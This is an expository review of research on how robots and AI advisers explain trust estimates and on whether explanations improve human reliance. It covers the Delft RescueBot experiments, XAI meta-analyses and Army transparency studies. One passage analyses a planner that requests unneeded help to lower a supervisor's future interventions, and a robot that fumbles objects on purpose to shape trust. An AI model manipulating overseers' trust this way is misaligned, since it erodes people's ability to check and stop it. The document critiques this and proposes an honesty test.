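To satisfy explanation accuracy, the robot must cite the inputs that changed the score. If slow radio replies caused half of the drop, a message that mentions only the storeroom is inaccurate, even if everything it says is true. The robot also shouldn't cite the score as the reason for something it would have done anyway. If it rechecks every room after an aftershock, no matter who searched it, it should give the aftershock as the reason.

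The last sentence of the message covers knowledge limits. Two sound reports out of three give an estimate of 0.6 by the beta calculation, but the true rate has a 95% probability of lying anywhere between 0.19 and 0.93. A rescuer who hears only "60% reliable" would reasonably think that the robot had measured the rate. "Two out of three" is just as short and shows how little evidence the robot has.

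None of this helps unless the robot acts on the rescuer's answer. If the rescuer says "storeroom 14", the robot should check that room and, if it is empty, restore the trust score.

### How the Delft robot kept score

*How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology, provides the most direct evidence on explaining trust estimates. In the study, 120 people played a simulated search and rescue game with a virtual robot called RescueBot. Each player had ten minutes to find six victims in a building with ten areas. The player and robot had to work together to carry critically injured victims or clear rocks. Only the robot could remove trees, and either could handle the other tasks alone. Players used preset buttons to announce a search, report a victim or ask for help.

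RescueBot kept separate scores for searching rooms, removing obstacles and rescuing victims. Each score was the sum of two beliefs:

$$\text{artificial trust} = \text{competence} + \text{willingness}$$

Both beliefs started at 0. The player's behavior then raised or lowered one or both by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, with bigger steps for more important tasks and for tasks that needed both partners. A separate confidence value, between 0 and 1, rose when successive observations were consistent. The willingness belief also included a preference term, because people tend to choose easier tasks, but the examples here leave it out.

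Suppose a player reports a critically injured victim and the robot finds nobody there. The robot lowers each belief by 0.4, so the score for rescuing victims falls from 0 to −0.8. If the player had reported a mildly injured victim, the robot would lower each belief by 0.2, and the score would fall to −0.4.

In one condition, the robot's message after the more serious false report began "Since you lied about finding a critical victim". But the robot's only evidence was that it had found nobody. *Communicating trust-based beliefs and decisions in human-AI teams* (Uleia, 2024), one of the student theses behind the experiment, describes a single rule for players who lie and players who fail to do what they promised. Because the program treated the two alike, "you lied" did not accurately explain why the score had changed. "I found nobody in area 3" would have been accurate and much easier for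 an honest player to answer.

### Why the sum is not enough

Adding the two beliefs together loses information that both partners need. By the rules in Uleia's thesis, three very different histories lead to the same score:

| What the robot has observed | Competence | Willingness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The player rescues a critically injured victim, then ignores two requests to help with others | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
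| The player makes a false report of a critically injured victim, then rescues a real one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the robot should keep watching. In the second, it should ask why the player isn't coming, since the player has shown they can do the work. In the third, it should perhaps check the player's next report. A player who sees only the 0 can't tell which case it reflects or what to do about it. Showing the two beliefs separately would identify the second case, but the player would need the list of events to tell the first from the third.

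The confidence value measures consistency, not the amount of evidence, so it doesn't solve this problem. According to Loghin (2024), it rises when the latest updates continue a trend and falls when they don't. A few successes in a row can therefore produce high confidence, while confidence may stay low for a player who succeeds seven times in ten, even after a hundred attempts. The robot has to give the number of observations to show how little evidence it has.

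Showing people the sum of their competence and willingness can also misrepresent what the robot will do. Uleia's bar chart showed half of that sum for each task, in green above 0.05, red below −0.05 and orange in between. But the robot relied on a player only if competence and willingness each reached a threshold, and neither threshold was below 0. A player with competence 0.6 and willingness −0.1 would see a green bar at 0.25, even though the robot would not rely on them.

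In Uleia's account, a robot with no confidence in its beliefs never relies on the player, while in Loghin's it always does. The published paper states that the students built the core of the model together, so at least one account is probably mistaken. An explanation of the score can't be accurate if the people who designed the score disagree about how it works.

### What explaining the score did

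The researchers compared five ways of communicating the robot's trust score with a baseline in which the robot reported its actions but not its trust. Before the game, all players learned that the robot would judge their competence and willingness and adapt to them, so those in the baseline group knew they had scores but never saw them. Afterwards, players rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations on five-point scales.

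| What players saw | Trust in the robot | Satisfaction | Robot's final belief in their competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score (baseline) | 3.66 | 3.79 | 0.66 |
| Live bar chart, no explanation | No significant change | No significant change | 0.80 |
| Chat messages explaining each change | 4.12 | 4.41 | 0.80 |
| Live charts with explanations | 4.24 | 4.31 | No significant change |
| Occasional text summaries with explanations | 4.09 | 4.51 | No significant change |
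| Occasional charts with explanations | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.82 |

All four explained versions raised trust and satisfaction significantly above the baseline, but the unexplained bar chart did not. Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that explaining the score improves trust but merely showing it doesn't. They may be right, but the evidence is indirect. The five versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that an explained score is better than an unexplained one. Uleia, who compared the bar chart with a baseline group of 22, found that the chart raised satisfaction significantly. The student theses share their data with the paper and are not replications, so the different result mostly shows how much the choice of players and tests matters.

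Differences between computers may also explain part of the pattern, because the game ran more slowly on Windows laptops. Uleia reports that everyone who saw the unexplained chart, which failed, used Windows, while the baseline group used a mixture. In Loghin's thesis, everyone who read text summaries, which succeeded, used a faster MacBook, while 10 of the 28 people in the baseline group used Windows. A slow robot could easily seem less trustworthy, since one item on the trust questionnaire asked whether it "works very quickly".

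The satisfaction results should also carry somewhat less weight. The questionnaire asked whether RescueBot's explanations of how it works were detailed enough and seemed complete. The baseline robot didn't explain its score at all, so it was always likely to do worse on these questions.

Players' behaviour changed less than their ratings. Compliance, the share of the robot's suggested tasks that players took on, did not differ significantly between conditions. In Loghin's comparison, players who read the summaries followed 2.5 suggestions on average and the others followed 3.0, but this difference was not significant either. Three of the versions, including the unexplained chart, raised the robot's estimate of players' competence. Either those players worked better or they learned what raised the estimate.

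Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Different students built the conditions, which varied in timing, format and content at the same time, so the effects of these differences can't be separated. The students recruited players through personal networks. Of the 120 players, 89 had a background in computer science and 96 were between 18 and 24. The mission lasted only ten minutes, and the scores were mostly high, so most players received good news about themselves.

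The experiment also did not test whether players came to rely on the robot more appropriately. That would require situations in which the robot was wrong and the player could have noticed.

### When the news is less good

A separate Delft experiment gives a better idea of how people react to bad news. In *The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork*, Guan (2024) split 40 people into two groups for a seven-minute version of the game with eight victims. The robot kept a single trust value between 0 and 1, starting at 0.7. A prompt reply added 0.05 and correct information added 0.1, while a slow reply, a missing reply or wrong information each subtracted 0.1.

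The trust value changed how the robot worked. Above 0.5, it asked the player whether to do optional tasks together, and above 0.7 it expected them to help. Between 0.3 and 0.5, it asked only about tasks that needed both partners. At 0.3 or below, it stopped asking, even when it found a critically injured victim it couldn't carry alone. One group heard the reason for the robot's behavior ("I will continue searching since my trust value is low"), and the other heard only what it was doing.

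That message is a good argument for explaining the score. The victim needs both partners, regardless of the robot's trust score for one of them, so a player who hears the reason can see that the robot's policy is bad and go to the victim. Without the reason, the player might assume the robot had found something more urgent.

| Measure | Trust explained | Trust not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (0 to 7) | 5.63 | 5.40 |
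| Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.56 |
| Rescue points (out of 36) | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| Robot's trust in the player, whole mission | 0.556 | 0.604 |
| Robot's trust in the player, middle of the mission | 0.503 | 0.588 |
| Players who felt that the robot didn't trust them enough | 9 | 2 |

Only the difference in the middle of the mission was statistically significant, and Guan chose the three phases partly based on the pattern in the data. The experiment was too small to detect any but large effects. The two versions were also fairly similar, because some messages to the group without explanations still gave the current trust value. So the lack of a significant gain in trust or satisfaction isn't strong evidence that explanations make no difference.

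The number of players who felt distrusted is more worrying. Guan suggests that players who learned of the robot's low trust may have become less willing to help it, which would have lowered the score further. A simpler possibility is that reading about the score made players reply late and lose points, because the messages with explanations were longer and players had 15 seconds to reply. Two players who received the explanations complained that the robot didn't wait long enough.

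In a pilot study, Guan had started the trust value at 0.5. New players missed some early requests, the value dropped, and the robot then made fewer requests, which left them few chances to recover. Starting at 0.7 gave them more room for mistakes, but a low value still led to fewer requests. A robot that explains a low trust value should therefore also offer a way to raise it. For example, "I'll ask you again at the next rock" is more useful than a promise to ask for help "when the trust value improves".

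Guan's scoring rule also moved a player's trust value gradually towards 0.5, whatever the player did, but its example messages don't mention this. A value of 0.7 could fall just because time had passed, and a message that cited only the player's last slow reply would leave out that cause.

The Delft experiments used similar games but gave different results. One plausible reason is that players in the larger experiment mostly heard that the robot's trust in them was rising, while in Guan's experiment that trust fell from 0.7 to about 0.5. If so, part of the increase in players' trust that seemed to come from explanations was a response to praise.

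### Should the robot admit that it distrusts someone?

Centeio Jorge and colleagues describe an artificial co-pilot that correctly believes its pilot can't fly safely in fog, so it calls for help. The pilot firmly disagrees, and hearing the reason could hurt their feelings and the teamwork. The researchers acknowledge that withholding information, or even deceiving people, might improve the relationship, but they consider it ethically problematic.

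A trust estimate would also be hard to conceal. The pilot will hear the call for help, and the rescuer will see the robot go back into rooms they have already searched. Both will look for a reason and may settle on one worse than the truth. Two of the players who heard no explanation from Guan's robot felt distrusted anyway. Concealment also leaves a mistaken score in place, because the only person who could correct it doesn't know about it.

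Much of the harm probably depends on what the robot says. It can usually explain its behaviour fully by reporting what it observed, such as "I found someone in storeroom 4", without judging the person by saying "I don't trust you". It should give that report when a change in the trust score affects what it does, and leave minor changes for the debriefing. For example, a rescuer carrying a casualty doesn't need to hear that a slow reply lowered their trust score by a tenth of a point.

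People who know the rules may also start acting to raise their score. One of Loghin's participants wrote that seeing a low score "makes me want to perform better", and another liked being able to see mistakes quickly and correct them. This helps the team if the score rewards useful work. But in the Delft game, a player gained 0.2 on both beliefs just by announcing a search of a new room. Five announcements could raise a player's score for competence at searching from 0 to the maximum of 1 before the player had opened a door. The robot took the points back, with a further penalty, only if it later found a victim or an obstacle that the player should have reported.

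Keeping the scoring rule secret would not fix it, because the robot would still count announcements as evidence of competence. Players who announced their searches out of habit would score higher than quiet players who searched just as well. Explaining the rule at least exposes the flaw, and the designer can then award points only for searches the robot has confirmed.

The objection that scoring is a form of surveillance is harder to answer. The Delft players signed consent forms and played a short game, but a rescuer can't easily refuse to work with the team's robot. The scores could also be kept after the mission, and a commander might use them to decide promotions, although the robot collected them to decide who should clear a doorway. An explanation doesn't make that use fair, and a good one may even make a score seem more authoritative than it should.

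The best reply is to collect less data. The robot can often ask "Can you take the stairwell?" instead of predicting the answer from the rescuer's past behaviour. When it needs a score, it should keep one only for the current task, show it to the rescuer before anyone else, and delete it after the debriefing unless the rescuer wants to dispute it. These limits make the robot's predictions somewhat worse, but that seems acceptable because a few hours of observations support only rough predictions anyway.

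### Disclosing the estimate of the human's trust

The robot may also estimate how much the rescuer trusts it. Stating a low estimate as fact ("You don't trust me") would be presumptuous and often wrong, since people take the controls for many reasons besides distrust. It could also pressure a rescuer who wants to seem cooperative, who might then hesitate to step in the next time, even if the robot needs to be stopped.

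When the robot acts on the estimate, it should still disclose it by describing what it saw and asking the rescuer about it: "You took over on both staircases. Shall I leave stairs to you?" The rescuer can accept the offer, decline it or explain what really happened.

Acting on a trust estimate without disclosing it can become manipulative. *When To Seek Help* (2024) models a robot that collects objects under a person's supervision. For each object, the robot either tries by itself or asks for help, and the person can step in if they expect it to fail. The robot can't observe the person's trust directly, so it estimates it and plans for the best team performance. Most participants were more likely to step in when their trust was low, and the robot's requests for help with complex tasks seemed to raise their trust.

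A robot may therefore ask for help because it expects to fail, or because it expects that asking will make the person less likely to interfere later. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of dropping an object, which would delay the team by five minutes, and asking for help takes one minute. Trying alone causes an average delay of half a minute, so on this task the robot should not ask. But if asking would also prevent two minutes of needless interventions later, a planner that minimizes only total time will ask anyway. The planner finds this tactic without anyone programming it to manipulate people, because it includes the person's trust among the things it can change.

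A useful test is whether the tactic would still work if the robot gave its real reason. "Please help, because I may drop this" passes, but "Please help, because it will make you less likely to stop me later" almost certainly doesn't. The simulated table-clearing robot that fumbled bottles on purpose fails the test, since the person would learn nothing from the fumbles if they knew the robot was pretending.

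Openness alone is not quite enough, because a robot can mislead people with real successes. Suppose it succeeds in 95% of dry corridors and 50% of smoky ones. If it searches ten dry corridors before entering a smoky one, the rescuer will probably trust it too much. The robot could even say truthfully that it started with the dry corridors to build trust. So a second condition is that the person's trust should end up closer to what the robot can do on the task at hand. The robot can meet this condition by adding, before it enters the smoke, "I fail in about half of these."

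Designers will need conditions like these because some researchers already explicitly aim to influence people's trust. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose moving from repairing trust to "satisficing", which ordinarily means settling for a level that is good enough. That level should depend on how reliable the robot is. If a robot usually drops glasses, the person's trust in it should be low enough that they still take the glass away.

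## Evidence from people who receive AI advice

Most experiments on whether explanations bring people's reliance closer to what a system can do have not involved robots. A person looks at a loan application, a photograph or a news claim, an AI recommends an answer, and the person decides. This is much simpler than the corridor example, but researchers have studied it often enough to estimate fairly well that the average benefit of an explanation is very small.

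### One more right answer in a hundred

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies. Its most useful comparison is between people who received an AI's answer with an explanation and people who received the answer alone. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved accuracy by a standardised effect of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

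A standardised effect divides the difference between two groups by the spread of individual scores:

$$g = \frac{\text{average with explanations} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

Expressing effects in standard deviations makes different tasks comparable but hides the practical size of the effect, which we can recover using a typical standard deviation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was 11.5 percentage points. At that standard deviation, an effect of 0.09 is about one percentage point, or one more right answer in a hundred. If we picked one person with explanations and one without at random, the one with explanations would score higher about 52 or 53 times in 100.

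The AI's answer helps much more than the explanation does. People who had both did better than people who had no help by 0.52, or about six percentage points on the same conversion.

The true effect may be smaller than one point. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is higher when, for example, researchers drop many participants from the analysis or don't report how they assigned people to groups. The effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those at low risk.

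The small size of this effect helps explain why individual experiments seem to contradict each other. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.09 takes about 1,900 people in each group. The used-car experiment had 60 people in each of four groups and, according to the paper, could reliably detect an overall effect of explanations only if that effect was at least 3.7 percentage points. Many smaller experiments will miss a real effect of one percentage point, and those that find a significant effect will tend to overestimate it.

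The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, 0.07 for those that show similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the AI's answer. Opposite effects on the two reliance ratios can also offset each other in these averages. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* found such opposite effects for example-based explanations.

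Haag's analysis covers only accuracy on classification tasks, so it can't show whether explanations save time or help people learn something useful for later. Some comparison groups also saw the AI's confidence, which may have reduced the added benefit of explanations.

### When the pair beats both partners

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested for what they call strong synergy, where people working with an AI do better than both the people alone and the AI alone. Across 106 experiments, the combination did better on average than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (−0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result.

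Who was better at the task did matter. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. People alone identified 81% of bird pictures and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. A plausible reason is that people who know birds can also tell when the AI has misjudged one, while people who are nearly guessing about reviews have no good basis for overruling it.

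Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that the experiments had given people little chance to learn, so they reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. A typical study lasted one session, with no practice cases and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

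| Experimental conditions with explanations | Number of effects | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations are most useful to people who can find out how reliable they are. Suppose an AI often cites low mileage when it wrongly calls a car's price reasonable. People who learn the right answer each time can come to distrust that reason. Without that feedback, they can judge only whether it sounds sensible.

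The evidence for this account is correlational. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the comparison is between experiments with different tasks, people and AI systems. If researchers who gave feedback also tended to choose tasks that people are good at, synergy would be higher in their studies even if feedback did nothing. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, the gap between tasks where people are better and tasks where the AI is better is 1.0, larger than the gap of about 0.6 that Berger and colleagues found for feedback. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding each of Vaccaro and colleagues' factors to their model in turn, and the direction of the results did not change. But ten papers are too few to separate several causes at once, and the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero.

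A newer experiment shows that feedback alone is not enough. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Some also read an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations didn't significantly change people's accuracy. People who read the neutral explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only the prediction, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance across the explanation groups was on wrong predictions.

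Participants had only 20 test cases, and the AI was wrong in about six, so they had little to learn from. Everyone got feedback, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have done more harm without it. Testing that would require a study that uses the same task, AI and explanations for everyone and randomly assigns who learns the outcomes.

### More trust is not better reliance

People tend to trust AI systems more when the systems are more explainable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

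Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation. The pooled correlation doesn't show what people did when the AI was wrong. It would appear whether explanations helped people recognise good systems or made them trust good and bad systems alike. Only the first would improve reliance. Some of the correlation may not come from explanations, because people who already like a system may rate everything about it more highly.

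### A reason as a sign of competence

One experiment shows how an AI's explanation can persuade people without helping them judge whether its answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants had help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on four of the eight. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of supporting details, with links to sources, or with both.

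| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(Participants agreed with many wrong answers even without an explanation because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

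Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification for a right answer at 5.52 with an explanation and 2.58 without one. For wrong answers, the ratings were 5.51 and 2.81, so participants rated explanations of wrong answers about as highly as explanations of right ones. Explanations also reduced their interest in asking more. When the answer was right, participants wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question 71% of the time without an explanation or sources, but only 28% of the time with an explanation.

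Participants did, however, rely less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. In one, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. An explanation can therefore expose a mistake, but only if the mistake is visible in it.

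Other displays can impress people in the same way. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, as well as its overall judgement. People followed the AI more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had arranged for it to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Across all cases, the extra display raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants' accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

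### The cost of checking

People may also accept a wrong answer because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In a simple version of this account, let $q$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, $L$ the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and $c$ the cost of a check that would catch the mistake. Checking is worthwhile when

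$$c < qL.$$

If the AI is wrong one time in five and a mistake is as bad as two minutes of extra work, checking its answer is worthwhile if it takes less than 24 seconds. An explanation reduces overreliance when it brings the time needed to check below that limit. It won't help if people could have checked just as easily without it, or if studying it takes as long as doing the task.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of them real. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the explanation group, it also highlighted its path, and when it was wrong, the path ran through a wall. In the first of five studies, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve unaided, but made no difference in the two smaller sizes.

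The later studies varied the other parts of the calculation. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. For example, a highlighted path takes less effort to check than a written list such as "left, up, right, up", which people have to turn into a route themselves. Paying people more for right answers also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts.

This account explains many earlier disappointing results. For example, when an AI answers a question about a passage, checking its explanation can mean reading the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question. But the maze was a favourable test, because every wrong answer came with an explanation that visibly broke the rules. In the earlier experiments on false explanations, some wrong answers came with convincing support, and making such an explanation easier to read might only make it more persuasive.

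### Explanations in conversation

Conversation could let people ask about whatever they doubt in an AI's advice. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared several ways to explain an AI's advice on loan applications. Their 306 participants each judged ten applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw no explanations. A second could browse five kinds of explanation on a dashboard. Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat, which also prompted one of these groups to compare the AI's reasoning with their own. The last group could type questions freely to an assistant built on GPT-4.

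| Explanations | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat with comparison | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chat | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 minutes |

Every kind of explanation, including the dashboard, made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI disagreed, so the effect doesn't depend on conversation. Only the GPT-4 chat had a significantly larger effect than the dashboard. People who talked to GPT-4 spent nearly three times as long as those with no explanations but gained almost nothing in accuracy, which didn't differ significantly between groups.

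He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. This fits well with the finding that the GPT-4 group did worst at identifying the features that mattered most to the AI, even though they could ask about them directly. The exact self-reliance figures are somewhat uncertain because the AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each person's ratio rests on at most three cases. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan.

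### Evidence to read

An alternative is to show people the sources behind the AI's answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources raised participants' agreement with right answers and lowered their agreement with wrong ones, while explanations alone did not have both effects. However, participants clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of the cases where sources were provided.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. To make the evidence easier to reach, they let participants open two evidence documents on the same screen. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of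 the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

With the documents this close, 64% of participants opened both for every claim. They reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 52%. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly.

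Explanations replaced some of the reading. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Reading less is risky unless the explanation is a good summary. Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to use the evidence less, so they may be more likely to miss its mistakes.

Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show whether evidence prevents explanations from causing overreliance. Participants also faced no penalty for choosing "do more research", which probably made them more cautious than they would be under pressure. The study's most useful finding for a designer is that people will read evidence if it is short and already in front of them.

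### Making people think first

If people skip the check, a designer can try to make them do it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people before they quickly accept the AI's suggestion, for example by making them wait for its help. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for the same purpose. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the method made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

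That trade-off remains. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the method to an AI's plans for a writing task, warns that too much interruption can overload people and make their work worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in a study of 373 people, three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be those who most need a prompt. Another method gives people only part of the AI's solution and has them finish it. This reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but it worked less well than showing the complete solution.

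He and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for doubt. All participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which is a common way to force people to think. Those given explanations still abandoned most of their right answers when the AI disagreed. One of the scripted chats asked participants to reconsider their own criteria, with little effect. Forcing people to think can't help much if they have no way to tell which answer is better.

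### What carries over to an agent that acts

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Rejecting the AI's answer took no more effort than accepting it. To overrule the robot, the rescuer has to notice the mistake, leave the casualty and reach the controls, while relying on it takes no effort. If people overrely on AI more when checking it takes more effort, they should overrely on agents more than on advisers, although the maze experiments didn't test this.

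Explanations probably also persuade people who work alongside an agent. Kim and colleagues' participants could take their time, and they still rated the reasons for false answers as highly as the reasons for true ones. A rescuer who hears "The floor may not hold" has less time to think and no link to open to check the claim.

But an agent's explanation may also add more than one right answer in a hundred. In many advice experiments, people could see everything the AI saw, such as the whole maze or every line of the loan application, whereas the robot can report sensor readings that the rescuer can't see. The benefit of sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment also suggests that new information helps, because the links led to facts that weren't in the question.

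An explanation's length matters more in the corridor than it did in the laboratory. The GPT-4 chat added about four minutes to each loan decision, which Haag's accuracy scores don't take into account. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also finds that the value of AI support depends on the task. Only three of the 106 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis tested a fixed division of labour, in which the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task. These combinations outperformed either partner alone by 0.22 on average, but the result was not significant. The rescuer and the robot divide their work in this way, so the advice literature gives little guidance on how to do it well.

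If Berger and colleagues are right about feedback, the robot's partner also has a problem when the robot turns back from a corridor, because nobody learns whether it was safe unless somebody goes in. The rescuer soon learns whether entering a corridor was a mistake. If the robot enters 30 corridors and turns back from ten others, six of them needlessly, the rescuer may see how all 30 entries ended and still not know that most of the retreats were unnecessary. After a mission, once it is safe, the team could inspect a few of the corridors the robot refused and compare what they find with the reasons it gave.

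## Evidence from people who act together with an agent

People in the advice experiments only had to judge the AI's answer, whereas the rescuer has to run a search and can only glance at the robot now and then. A smaller group of experiments comes closer to the rescuer's situation by giving people their own work alongside an agent that plans or acts. But few of these agents made mistakes, and an experiment can't show whether people rely on an agent appropriately if the agent is always right.

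### Three Army programmes

The US Army Research Laboratory tested its SAT model in three programmes. The model sorts what an agent discloses into actions, reasons and projected outcomes. Two reviews cover these programmes. The model's developers wrote *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, and Bhaskara (2017) wrote *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.

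In IMPACT, college students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles defending a base. An agent recommended Plan A, and the student accepted it or chose Plan B. Before each decision, the student also received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant.

In the RoboLeader experiments, participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages from command. An agent called RoboLeader occasionally recommended a change of route.

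The Autonomous Squad Member was a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. It chose its own actions, such as taking cover or going around an obstacle. Participants monitored its actions on a display while watching for threats.

Only the mule acted without approval for each step. The other two agents planned and then waited for a person to decide, which is an important similarity to the advice studies.

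### Accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones

Mercado and colleagues ran the first IMPACT experiment with three versions of the display. Bhaskara gives enough of the results to work out how often students decided correctly with each:

| What the agent showed | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% |
| The plan and its reasons | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, its reasons and its uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

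Giving reasons significantly improved both figures. Adding statements of uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", significantly improved only the rejection of wrong plans.

Explanations in the advice experiments tended to make people accept more of everything. Here, students accepted more right plans while their acceptance of wrong ones fell from 45% to 19%. To see how much this matters, let $h$ be the share of right plans that people accept, $c$ the share of wrong plans they reject, and $p$ the share of the agent's plans that are right. People decide correctly in a share $ph + (1-p)c$ of cases. Accepting every plan would be correct in a share $p$. Their judgement therefore improves on blind acceptance only if

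$$p < \frac{c}{c + 1 - h}.$$

With the plan alone, the limit is 0.70. Students supervising an agent that was right 80% of the time would have done better to accept everything. With reasons the limit rises to 0.84, and with uncertainty as well it rises to 0.88. (This assumes that people would accept and reject at the same rates whatever the agent's reliability, which is a simplification.)

The students probably did so well because they could check the agent's reasons against other information. Suppose the agent chooses a boat for its speed, and one of the intelligence messages reports engine trouble. A student who sees only "send the boat" has to work out unaided that the engine trouble undermines the choice, but one who sees "the boat is fastest" can spot the problem at once. According to Bhaskara, the information supporting the agent's recommendation was always accurate, even though the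 recommendation could be wrong. The experiment therefore tested only accurate reasons, and false ones might have made the students do worse.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display that separated projected outcomes from uncertainty. The Army review reports that performance was again best when the agent disclosed the most. Bhaskara, writing earlier, was more cautious because the 2016 account of that experiment gave no statistics for this result.

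The RoboLeader results are less encouraging. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which RoboLeader recommended a new route with no reason, with a short reason ("Dense Fog"), or with the same reason and the time since it had received the report ("1 hour"). In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Those who saw the short reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw none. Those who also saw the time accepted about as many wrong recommendations as those who saw no reason. The share of right recommendations that people rejected did not differ between the three versions.

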